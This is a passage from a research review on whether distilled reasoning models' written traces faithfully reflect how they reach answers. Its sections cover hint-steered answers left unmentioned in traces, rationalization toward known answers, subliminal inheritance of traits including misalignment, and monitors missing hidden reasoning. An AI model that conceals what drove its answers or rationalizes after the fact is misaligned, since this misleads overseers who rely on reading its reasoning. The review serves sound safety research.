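| LSAT, analytical reasoning | 37% → 80% | 40% → 93% | 32% → 89% |
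| LSAT, logical reasoning | 79% → 85% | 86% → 92% | 85% → 91% |
| LSAT, reading comprehension | 86% → 86% | 85% → 90% | 86% → 89% |
| GPQA | 38% → 61% | 40% → 64% | 42% → 63% |

On the first three tasks, the distilled model started at or below chance and gained an average of 55 points from its trace, while the other two models gained about 8. On the other six, all three models started with an average accuracy between 59% and 60%. The distilled model then gained 13.5 points and the others about 16. Accuracy gains don't measure how often the trace changed an answer, since some changes are for the worse, but the results on these six tasks show no sign that the distilled model needed its trace more.

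Before reasoning, the two smaller distilled models did about as well as guessing on all nine tasks. A model that guesses among five options will change its answer about 80% of the time once it works out a real one, so a high rate of change was almost guaranteed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also report that distilled models started out less certain. On a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (every option equally likely), they averaged 0.59 on CSQA, compared with 0.13 for the models trained by reinforcement learning. A score of 0.59 still means that they preferred some options, but with accuracy at 20%, those preferences were unrelated to the right answer. This suggests that the models were mishandling the instruction to answer at once.

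*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found separate evidence that forced answers are unreliable on distilled models. The study trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through a trace. In the 14B and 32B R1-Distill models, the probe became more accurate in the second half of the trace while the forced answers became less accurate. The models had more of the information they needed, but forcing an answer did not bring it out. Some of the late jumps in confidence could have the same cause, particularly if the last step of the trace states the answer and the model only has to copy it.

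*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) avoids the problem by looking inside distilled versions of R1. It found that answer tokens consistently draw on trace tokens, and that small changes to the model's internal activity during the trace can flip the answer. This is good evidence that distilled models use their traces, but the study did not compare them with other kinds of reasoning model, so it cannot show that distilled models use their traces more.

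### Adding a few expert traces to the training

A controlled experiment gives better support to the idea that learning from traces increases reliance on them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, started from one small chat model, Qwen2.5-3B, and varied only its training. They cut each trace after every token and measured how far the probability of the final answer was from its value after the full trace:

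CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability of the answer after k tokens, T is the length of the trace, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is close to zero for a model whose answer is already fixed before the trace begins.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered CIR on 19 of 40 puzzle tasks. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which CIR had ended near zero, such as rotating a matrix or counting bits. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on traces written by a stronger model, o3-mini, with the answers left out, which amounts to distillation on a very small scale. CIR ended at about 0.05 with no expert traces, between 0.18 and 0.28 with 2 or 8 traces, and at about 0.4 with 64 or 512. On a matrix task, the model now wrote out each intermediate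 matrix instead of vague plans, and its accuracy rose.

CIR had stayed low mostly on tasks that the model could learn without a trace. When Yu and colleagues trained it to answer such tasks directly, it did about as well as when they trained it to reason first. So the model learned a method from the expert traces that depended on writing out its reasoning, whereas with reinforcement learning alone it had found one that did not. R1-Distill models learned from far more traces and had no reinforcement learning afterwards, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

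### Steering an answer without explaining it

The cue experiment of Lewis-Lim and colleagues gives little support to the idea that a model that relies on its trace reveals more in it. They used two cues, a Stanford professor's opinion and a block of metadata containing an answer, and corrected the acknowledgement rates for chance switches. With the professor's opinion, the rates on CSQA and GPQA were 33% to 51% for the distilled models and 40% to 42% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. With the metadata, they were 0% to 41% for the distilled models and 33% to 72% for the others. The two smaller distilled models almost never acknowledged the metadata.

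Yet in the two smaller distilled models, traces that did not mention the cue often still steered the model towards the cued option. Their confidence curves resembled those of traces that mentioned the cue, so the curves alone could not distinguish the two kinds of trace.

One of the questions is where you would find magazines alongside many other printed works. Suppose a model would normally choose the bookstore, but the prompt includes a professor's opinion that the answer is the train station. The model might then write, "Travellers want something to read. Station kiosks sell magazines, newspapers and paperbacks. The train station fits best." If someone deletes the sentence about kiosks, the model may well go back to the bookstore, so the trace does affect the answer. But the model wrote about travellers because of the professor's opinion, which doesn't appear in the trace.

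Tests of causal reliance measure how the trace affects the answer. They do not measure how the cue affects which trace the model writes, so they can show strong reliance on a trace that doesn't mention the cue. The reverse also occurs. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, the trace could openly credit the cue yet hardly change the model's confidence.

The problem with initial answers applies here too. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored only 20% on CSQA without a trace, so its confidence in any answer, cued or not, would tend to start low and rise. Zaman and Srivastava provide stronger evidence that a trace can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, because they moved such traces into prompts that didn't contain it. However, the models in which they found this effect were small and had not been trained on R1's traces.

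### False steps and planted conclusions

Another way to test reliance is to keep the trace but change part of it. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* with four R1-Distill models, QwQ-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview (OR1). They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 88 MMLU questions about general facts. They took traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B so that every model got the same text, and also repeated the tests with each model's own traces.

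The inserted-step test adds a step that restates the answer options wrongly, either by shifting every label by one place or by altering the option the trace had favoured so that it is no longer correct. Some versions read like ordinary reasoning ("Let me check the options again"), while others include the statement that "a reliable external correction has just come in". The model then writes the rest of the trace. It passes if it points out the mistake and keeps its original conclusion, or if it accepts the false step and changes its conclusion to match.

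In one example, the option "19%" was labeled B, but the inserted step listed it under C. QwQ-32B neither objected to the new labels nor used them, and still concluded "B) 19%". This counted as a failure because the inserted step had no visible effect on what followed.

Larger R1-Distill models passed more often. On GPQA, the average pass rate was 45.5% for the 7B model, 46.1% for the 8B, 55.0% for the 14B and 57.8% for the 32B. Reinforcement learning seemed to matter much less than size, with QwQ-32B at 58.1% and OR1 at 55.9%.

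This does not mean that larger models depend more on their traces, because a model can pass by rejecting the false step, and a small model may fail because it loses track of the labels. Xiong and colleagues also did not insert harmless steps to control for chance changes. The wording of the false step mattered about as much as model size. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B passed 46% of the time when the shifted labels looked like ordinary reasoning and 63% when they came as an external correction.

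Two further tests measure the link between the trace and the final answer. Xiong and colleagues add a false conclusion to the end of the trace, either as a bare statement that another option is right or with a plausible argument written by GPT-4o mini. They then collect two answers, one where the model may write an explanation first, as it normally would, and one where it must answer immediately. Draft reliance is how often these two answers agree. Draft-answer consistency is how often the model's answer matches the false conclusion.

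For example, one question asks what percentage of people from Tunisia gave a certain response in a survey. The edited trace ends with the answer B, 39%. When QwQ-32B had to answer immediately, it chose B. When it could explain itself first, it wrote that 39% was inconsistent with the data for Tunisia and chose A, 24%. The trace fails on draft reliance because the two answers differ. It passes on consistency only for the immediate answer.

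On GPQA, the immediate and explained answers of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B differed in about a third of cases, so a monitor that reads only the trace would miss reasoning in the explanation. QwQ-32B had the highest draft reliance on GPQA (83.8%) but the lowest consistency (19.5%). It usually rejected the planted conclusion with or without an explanation, and two rejections count as agreement. High draft reliance therefore doesn't mean that a model accepts its trace's conclusion.

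### The same model after more reinforcement learning

The cleanest comparison is between R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and OR1, because OR1 is the same distilled model after further reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each accepted a planted conclusion.

| Planted conclusion | GPQA: R1-Distill | GPQA: OR1 | MMLU: R1-Distill | MMLU: OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare, with explanation | 17.4% | 14.5% | 74.1% | 41.9% |
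| Bare, immediate answer | 40.5% | 23.6% | 70.7% | 37.5% |
| Argued, with explanation | 42.8% | 28.1% | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Argued, immediate answer | 62.6% | 53.6% | 92.0% | 60.4% |
| Average | 40.8% | 29.9% | 81.8% | 49.6% |

Consistency fell in every condition, and only the 3-point fall on GPQA in the first row could plausibly be due to chance. Consistency fell by a similar amount when the models worked from their own traces. OR1's tendency to repeat itself on MMLU does not explain its fall in consistency, which was just as large when it had to answer immediately. Its MMLU explanations after an argued conclusion averaged over 6,600 tokens, compared with 14 for R1-Distill.

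QwQ-32B, which also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, was even less consistent, at 19.5% on GPQA and 13.4% on MMLU. The four R1-Distill models scored 39% to 47% on GPQA and 57% to 82% on MMLU. By this measure, distilled models follow their traces more.

### Does a model that rejects the conclusion ignore its trace?

Xiong and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens a model's internal preferences and makes it less sensitive to its trace. If so, OR1's traces would be a worse guide to its answers than R1-Distill's. But every planted conclusion was false, and most of the trace before it usually supported a different one, so a model that relied on the whole trace might well reject the planted conclusion. Xiong and colleagues accept that answers inconsistent with the planted conclusion can be more accurate, but say they are more interested in consistent behaviour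 than in correct answers.

Several results support the view that these models check the trace. QwQ-32B rejected most planted conclusions on GPQA, yet the trace raised its accuracy there from 40% to 64% in tests by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, so it was not ignoring its traces. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B accepted bare conclusions on GPQA 40.5% of the time when it had to answer immediately but only 17.4% when it could explain itself first, so extra reasoning helped it reject them. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, reinforcement learning after training on expert traces was associated with a rise in causal reliance.

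*First Try Matters* (2025) found that reinforcement learning after distillation, including on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, mainly improves the first answer a trace arrives at. Later reflection mostly confirms that answer. A model trained this way might learn to give more weight to its first worked-out answer than to the last line of the trace. It would then reject a planted ending because it relies on an earlier part of the same text.

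The MMLU results fit this less well. MMLU questions ask for facts that a model may have memorized, and consistency fell by 32 points on them, compared with 11 on GPQA. R1-Distill started higher on MMLU, but the drop was also proportionally larger (39% of its starting value, against 27%). On questions that need little reasoning, OR1 may well be answering from memory, regardless of the conclusion in its trace.

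Deleting everything before the planted conclusion would help distinguish the two explanations. If OR1 still gave its original answer, that answer could not have come from the deleted reasoning. Researchers could also plant a correct conclusion at the end of a mistaken trace. A model that checks its trace should accept many of these corrections, while a model that ignores its trace should accept hardly any.

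A model can be justified in rejecting its trace's conclusion and still not explain the change to the reader. In the Tunisia example, QwQ-32B's trace chooses B, but the model answers A and argues against B without mentioning that its trace chose it. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests for this by putting flawed reasoning at the start of a trace and letting the model continue. To pass, the output must hold one position throughout or openly explain any change, and the flawed reasoning must alter the position taken in either the trace or the answer. The test uses only cases in which the flawed reasoning contradicts what the model had concluded on its own.

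Their results support the finding that reinforcement learning matters. For MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B, they compared versions trained only on examples, as in distillation, with versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning. The pass rate was lower after reinforcement learning, falling from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo. The size trend did not reappear. R1-Distill-Llama-70B passed slightly less often than the 8B version (56.5% and 58.5%), and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B passed only slightly more often than the 7B (64.2% and 61.4%). Distilled models also did not always pass more often than others, since Qwen3-32B passed 73.3% of the time.

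This test cannot fully distinguish ignoring a trace from checking it either. A model that spots the flaw, says so and returns to its original answer meets the first requirement but fails the second, because its position has not changed. Some of the fall after reinforcement learning could therefore come from models getting better at catching mistakes. Across the 12 models in the main test, though, the most common failure was an unexplained change of position. In the R1-Distill models, the inconsistency was often between the reasoning and the final answer.

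### The missing teacher

None of these comparisons shows whether a student depends on its trace more than its teacher does. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-R1, and Han and colleagues tested only its students. Xiong and colleagues used R1's traces but did not test how R1 answers from an edited trace.

Boppana and colleagues come closest to answering this question. They applied the same methods to R1 (671 billion weights) and four models distilled from it, using questions from across MMLU. At every point in the trace, they used a probe to predict the model's final answer from its internal activity. Averaged over the whole trace, the probe was right 88% of the time for R1, 73% for the 32B student, 72% for the 14B, 64% for the 7B and 55% for the 1.5B. Its accuracy was high early in R1's traces, but for the 1.5B student it started near chance and rose sharply only in the second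 half.

The students therefore seem to settle on their answers later, as the necessity argument predicts for weaker models. On one history question, the probe put R1's confidence above 90% before it had written anything, yet R1 still wrote in its trace that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA, R1's answer emerged much more gradually. The difference between teacher and student on MMLU may therefore mostly reflect how hard the questions are for each model, and a small model that had never learned from R1 might show the same pattern.

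The comparison has other weaknesses. Boppana and colleagues used a later release of R1 than the one whose traces trained the students. Their probes for the 14B and 32B students worked at some layers and failed at others, perhaps because the probes' training was unstable, so those two scores may be too low. They left the students out of the GPQA tests because the questions were too hard for the smaller ones. Probes also show when the answer becomes readable inside the model, but not whether changing the trace would change the answer. R1's weights are public, so researchers could test this by planting false conclusions in its traces and comparing its answers with those of its students.

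## Does a student inherit how faithful its teacher is?

A student reliably learns its teacher's writing style, but it doesn't always learn the link between the teacher's reasoning and answers. How much of that link it learns depends on how developers choose the traces and set up the training. Students can also acquire traits that nobody could find by reading the traces. The studies tested distilled models directly, but most examined whether a trace fits the answer or whether a student can use its teacher's steps. None gave the same hint test to a teacher, its student and the student before distillation, which would directly measure inherited faithfulness.

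### What the training rewards

For a question q, a trace r and an answer a, the quantity that distillation minimizes has two parts:

−log P(r, a | q) = −log P(r | q) − log P(a | q, r)

The first part rewards writing the teacher's words. The second rewards giving the right answer after those words, whether the student got it from the trace or straight from the question. *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about why someone took a swimsuit to a ski resort. One answer option is to swim in a heated pool, so a student can match "swimsuit" with "swim" and ignore the trace.

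Developers usually keep only traces with correct answers, so in the training data, following the trace gives the same answer as the shortcut of predicting it directly from the question. A student can then score equally well whether or not it uses its trace. The shortcut is less of a risk in hard mathematics, where the question alone is rarely enough to predict the answer.

Ordinary training questions are unlikely to contain hints such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, so the student gets few examples of its teacher's reasoning traces mentioning or omitting a hint's influence. When the student is given a hint, it has to generalize from other text.

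### Does the trace fit the answer?

Researchers were already studying this link in 2023, before reasoning models were common. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, used a score called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). An observer, usually another language model, tries to predict the student's answer a′ from the question alone, and then from the question and the trace:

LAS = accuracy(q, r → a′) − accuracy(q → a′)

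If the observer is right 55% of the time without the trace and 90% with it, LAS is 35 points, whether or not a′ is correct. A high score means the trace points to the answer the student gave, but the student may have chosen the answer first and then written an argument to fit it. By this formula, a trace that simply states the answer also scores well.

*SCOTT* first checked 100 GPT-3 explanations and found that 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. In a typical example from a different model, the question was whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. The model answered no, explaining that the back is part of the body and not a fruit.

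To get better traces, the researchers gave a teacher with 20 billion weights the correct answer and favoured words that this answer made more likely. Human annotators judged that 63% of these traces supported the answer, compared with 48% of ordinary traces. Students with 3 billion weights generally had higher LAS after training on the improved traces. Since only the traces had changed, this is good evidence that students inherit inconsistency from their teachers.

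The teacher had been told the answer, so its traces could not describe how it would have found the answer itself. The students inherited reasoning that was consistent with its conclusion, which is a weaker property than faithfulness.

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut. They had the teacher argue for a wrong answer and trained the student to give that answer after reading the argument. The question alone no longer determines the answer, so the student has to use the trace. This raised LAS further and left accuracy about the same.

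Dai and colleagues later compared several methods, with ChatGPT as the teacher and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the student. The table gives LAS in points for two observers.

| Model | ChatGPT as observer | GPT-4 as observer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 41.1 | 36.3 | 38.7 |
| Ordinary distillation | 40.8 | 29.8 | 35.3 |
| *SCOTT* | 36.2 | 29.4 | 32.8 |
| Trace and answer as separate tasks | 6.6 | −0.1 | 3.3 |
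| Dai and colleagues' method | 40.8 | 31.6 | 36.2 |

The method that scored about 3 trains one student on two tasks: given a question, it writes either a trace or an answer, depending on which is requested. The trace is never part of the input for the answer, so the student's trace can support B while its answer is C. Dai and colleagues also split the training into two tasks, but in their second task the student answers from the question and the trace together, and LAS stays high. So the low score comes from leaving the trace out of the answer's input, not from having two tasks.

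It is harder to say whether ordinary distillation loses anything. The student scored 0.3 points below its teacher with ChatGPT as the observer and 6.5 points below with GPT-4. ChatGPT was also the teacher, and it may interpret text in its own style more easily. *SCOTT* did worse than ordinary distillation in this comparison, contrary to the SCOTT paper's own results. The comparison also has no score for the base student, so it can't show whether distillation strengthened or weakened the link.

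### Does the evidence still drive the answer?

A stricter test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes too. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, 2026) did this with questions about scientific papers. They edited one fact in a paper so that the paper supported a different answer, and adjusted any passages that depended on that fact. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly from the original paper gave the same answer for the edited one, which they call bypass. The student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the teacher was a larger Qwen3 model.

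| Training | Correct on original paper | Correct on edited paper | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base student) | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| Teacher's traces | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |

Both kinds of distillation made the student more accurate but less responsive to the paper it was given. The share of the student's relevant claims that the paper supported also fell, from 69.8% to 64.2% after distillation on the teacher's traces and to 57.0% after on-policy distillation. Bypass is measured on different questions for each model, because it counts only those the model first answered correctly, but the drop in accuracy on edited papers doesn't have this weakness.

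On-policy distillation increased bypass by about 20 points on questions where the base student most strongly preferred the original answer before seeing the paper, and by about 5 points where that preference was weakest. Distillation seems to have made the student rely more on its existing preferences. If a student's trace cites the paper but its answer comes from memory, the trace is unfaithful, though this experiment tested only the answers, not whether the traces disclosed where they came from.

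Xu and colleagues used a remedy similar to the one in *SCOTT*. They trained the student on pairs of papers that support different answers to the same question, so that the same answer could not be correct for both. Bypass fell to 25.9%, still above the base student's rate, and accuracy on the original papers was 51.9%.

### Reasons written for a known answer

Developers sometimes show the teacher the answer because it can't solve the problem alone. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects the student. A model wrote two sets of traces for the same 935 mathematics problems. For one set it saw only the problem, and for the other it also saw the answer and had to write a trace that arrived at it. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and trained Qwen3-8B on each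 set.

The student trained on ordinary traces scored 95.1% on MATH-500, about the same as before training, while the student trained on traces written towards a known answer scored 78.9%. In the training data, the answer appeared in the first fifth of the text in 47.4% of the known-answer traces and 26.6% of the ordinary ones. The students showed the same pattern on new problems whose answers they had not seen, with rates of 48.7% and 36.5%. A gap of about 9 points remained on problems that both students solved, so failures do not fully explain the difference.

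Asking the model to argue towards the answer caused most of the harm. When the model could see the answer but was told to derive it first, the resulting student scored 90.7%. Lee and colleagues mostly trained a model on its own traces, but they also found a penalty, on average, when they trained a smaller model on another model's traces. An early answer is only a rough sign of rationalization, since a model may openly state a guess and then check it. Still, the result shows that a student can learn to start from a conclusion and write reasoning to fit it, and filtering for correct answers won't remove the traces that teach this.

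A chemistry experiment shows that a student can learn from explanations of answers its teacher would not have reached alone. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, used the model Kimi K3 to teach a smaller one to predict the products of reactions. Many of the problems left out the chemical that drives the reaction, and the teacher, working alone, typically concluded that nothing would happen. But when it wrote the training traces, the researchers showed it the recorded product, and it explained the reaction well. After further training on its own correct answers, the student overtook its teacher on these reactions.

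### Copied style and copied reasoning

The same experiment shows how easily style passes to a student. Before distillation, the student wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" in every trace. Only 11% of the teacher's traces contained one, and after distillation 13% of the student's did. When prompted to consider alternatives, the student used these phrases 2.4 times as often but was no more accurate. The amount of doubt in a student's trace may therefore reflect its training text more than its uncertainty about the answer.

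Students also seem to copy the length of their teacher's traces only superficially. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared DeepSeek-R1 and its six R1-Distill students with ordinary chat versions of the same small models. The students wrote about as much as R1 overall, but their trace lengths matched R1's only weakly from problem to problem (a correlation of 0.32). The correlation for the chat models was 0.39, a difference that could be due to chance. R1 wrote more on problems that take people longer (a correlation of 0.64). This pattern was weaker in the chat models (0.53) and weaker still in the distilled ones (0.34). Length is a crude measure of reasoning, but a student that had learned when to reason at greater length should have been closer to R1 than the chat models were on both measures.

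Other researchers have looked at individual sentences. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, had distilled models solve new problems, then fed each trace to the teacher, the base student and the distilled student. For every sentence they calculated how likely each model was to write it at that point:

p(sentence) = exp(average of log p(token))

If the teacher gives a sentence 0.6 and the base student gives it 0.2, the sentence counts as coming from the teacher. If those numbers are reversed, it counts as coming from the base student. If both give it 0.3 but the distilled student gives it 0.7, distillation has boosted something both models could already write. If all three models give it nearly the same number, the sentence is shared.

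Teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the model restates the problem and plans, and were more common in correct answers. So students write like their teachers on problems they have never seen. But the method compares how probable the wording is, so a stock opening could count as a teacher sentence even if nothing later depended on it. The link with correct answers also doesn't show that teacher sentences made the answers correct.

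*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) examines more directly how a student uses the text. In a Transformer, components called attention heads determine which earlier text the model draws on at each point. Some heads repeatedly attend to a few sentences, and the researchers treat the sentences that receive most of this attention as pivotal. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on traces from a teacher, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, then had both models read 128 of the teacher's traces.

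After distillation, the two models ranked the sentences more similarly. The rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on mathematics and from 0.67 to 0.71 on MMLU. The overlap between their top five sentences (the number shared divided by the number of distinct sentences across both lists) rose from 0.33 to 0.41 on mathematics and from 0.23 to 0.31 on MMLU, or roughly half a sentence more in common. The student therefore seems to pick up some of its teacher's way of reading a trace, but most of the agreement existed before distillation. High attention to a sentence also doesn't prove that the sentence affected the answer.

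Whether a student can use its teacher's steps is a separate question. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could finish a correct solution when given the first 25%, 50% or 75% of it. Across 1,000 solutions, the success rate was 71.0% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, 85.5% at 1.7 billion and 91.9% at 4 billion. On the solutions that the smallest model failed to finish most often, its success rate was 48.0%, compared with 84.8% for the largest model. Some of that difference would occur by chance, because these solutions were selected using the smallest model's failures.

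This tests ability rather than faithfulness, but it exposes a risk for very small students, which may learn to write steps they cannot use and get their answers some other way. In the experiments with planted conclusions, however, R1-Distill models often followed their traces, so copying a teacher's style does not generally stop the trace from influencing the answer.

### Traits that the traces do not show

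All of this concerns things a careful reader could in principle find in the training text. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data that appear unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect, and *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes and reproduces it.

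In the basic experiment, researchers give a teacher a trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls. The teacher then writes number sequences, computer code or reasoning traces, and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait. A student trained on the filtered output tends to prefer owls too. In the original study, students also acquired misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour.

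The effect can be very large, but it varies. In the reproduction, a Qwen model trained on ordinary number sequences named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of responses. After training on sequences from a teacher told to favour Trump, the figure was about 78%. A Ministral model showed almost no effect, and a few animals became less popular after training on sequences from teachers told to favour them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transmission in eight further tasks, but results varied even within the summary-writing task, where a preference for whales passed on almost completely and one for giraffes did not pass on at all.

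Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to start from the same model, and a simplified version of their argument explains why. Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between that change and δ is

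δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The step can therefore move the student towards the trait but not away from it, whatever the input is about. This guarantee no longer holds if the teacher and student start from different weights, because the same change δ may not produce the trait in the student.

Later work shows that shared starting weights greatly help a trait pass from teacher to student but are not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small Pythia models on number sequences and compared them with control students whose teachers had no trait. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than any control did, and the animal's probability was typically 35 percentage points higher than in the matched control. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training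 data in a different order, only 19% of students passed that test, typically with a gain of 0.8 points. Preferences also passed weakly between models of different sizes and designs.

On-policy distillation, where the student writes the training text itself, weakens the protection. With this method, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs that started from the same model, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. They also found the effect when training all of a model's weights, which is evidence against the claim in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect results from LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights.

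The R1-Distill models started from Qwen and Llama weights rather than DeepSeek's and learned from fixed traces, so they are in the less exposed group. A pruned model retrained on its parent's outputs is closer to the original condition, because its remaining weights come from the parent.

Reading the training traces would not reveal such a trait because no single trace has to contain anything unusual. For example, a teacher with the trait might choose "thus" over "so" slightly more often. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced the effect largely to rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53 on a scale where guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1. In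 Tang and colleagues' Pythia models, the frequencies of the numbers alone carried 40% to 92% of the effect, but noticing the difference in frequencies would require thousands of sequences and a comparison set from a teacher without the trait.

The worry for monitoring is that a student could inherit its teacher's tendency to misbehave or hide its reasons. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a misaligned teacher could make its student more misaligned through mathematics problems alone. The effect was smaller than with more varied text, and the student did not become as misaligned as the teacher. No one has tested whether a habit of leaving influences out of the trace can pass on in this way. A filter on the training traces could miss such a habit, so a developer would have to run hint tests on the student to look for it.

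## Can a distilled model's answers improve while its written steps get worse?

Jiang and colleagues trained a small model on a stronger model's solutions and found that its answers to medical exam questions became more accurate, while a larger share of its written steps were false. Anyone with enough medical knowledge can spot these errors, unlike a trait passed on through subliminal learning. The researchers compared the same model before and after distillation, which gives direct evidence about step accuracy. The evidence about faithfulness is indirect, because they planted no hints and did not test which steps the model used.

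### Better answers, more false steps

The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote solutions to training questions from MedQA-USMLE, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Jiang and colleagues kept the solutions with correct answers and trained Qwen3-8B on them. The original and distilled versions of Qwen3-8B then answered 1,273 test questions. Their traces were short, averaging 8.8 steps before distillation and 7.0 after.

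Each version answered every question 64 times. The most common answer was correct for 74.7% of questions before distillation and 84.4% after. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy also shrank, from 9.6 points to 3.4. Accuracy rose less, from 72.9% to 76.3%, when the model answered once, always choosing the most likely next token, which is closer to what most users would see.

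To check the steps, Jiang and colleagues took one trace per question and showed each step on its own to another language model, Kimi-K2.6, together with the question, the options and the correct answer. The judge had to ignore tone and confidence and label the step correct, false or uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain steps,

step error rate = false steps ÷ (false steps + correct steps)

The share of false steps rose from 30.6% to 50.3% after distillation, compared with 17.3% in the teacher's own traces. The published counts work out to 2.4 false steps per trace before distillation and 3.2 after, while correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2. If the number of correct steps had held steady, the error rate would have risen only to about 37%, so most of the increase came from the loss of correct steps.

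### What the controls rule out

Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison in many ways. The table gives the step error rate for each.

| Check | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Only questions both versions answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% |
| Answer key hidden from the judge | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Writing styles swapped | 26.1% | 47.7% |
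| Traces split by sentence | 60.1% | 77.5% |
| GLM-4-32B as judge | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Hunyuan-A13B as judge | 18.2% | 26.0% |
| Weaker teacher | 30.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-14B as student | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B as student | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as student | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Clinician as judge | 27.4% | 40.7% |

The increase also appears on the 784 questions that both versions got right, so wrong answers do not explain it. More than a third of the distilled student's steps would therefore be false even in traces filtered for correct answers. Ordinary models have this problem too. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

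Hiding the answer key from the judge tests whether it marked steps as false only because they considered a wrong option. Most of the gap remained, but the large increase in errors among steps that propose or weigh diagnoses became doubtful. Their error rate rose from 31.1% to 61.8% when the judge could see the key, but from 33.2% to 43.3% when it could not. With the key hidden, the difference within questions could be due to chance.

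Style could also confound the comparison, because the original student often wrote numbered outlines and the distilled one wrote smoother prose. Jiang and colleagues had Kimi-K2.6 rewrite each version's steps in the other's style and then judge them. The gap did not shrink, though the check is not fully independent because the same model did both tasks. Splitting both sets of traces into sentences raised all the error rates, since each sentence could contain several claims, but the distilled student still did worse.

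Judging each step alone could also penalize a model for raising a false idea that it later withdraws. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) points out that such a trace can be accurate as a whole. But Jiang and colleagues' student model corrected itself in 8.2% of steps, up from 6.8%, which is too small a rise to explain a 20-point increase in errors.

The other two model judges give weaker support than the table suggests, because they left more than half of the steps unlabelled. If all those steps were correct, the increase would be only 1.6 points under GLM-4-32B and 0.25 points under Hunyuan-A13B. Kimi-K2.6 left about 9% of steps unlabelled, and its gap stays at about 18 points whether those steps count as correct or false.

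The clinician's audit is therefore important, but it covered only 150 steps, which one expert judged without knowing which model had written them. If each model supplied about 50, the 13-point difference between the two versions of the student has a margin of error of roughly 18 points, so it could be due to chance. The contrast with the teacher is much clearer, since the clinician's estimated error rate for the teacher's steps was only 2.4%. Error rates also vary widely between judges, and the estimate that half of the steps are false comes from Kimi-K2.6. There is better evidence that the error rate increased than there is for its exact level.

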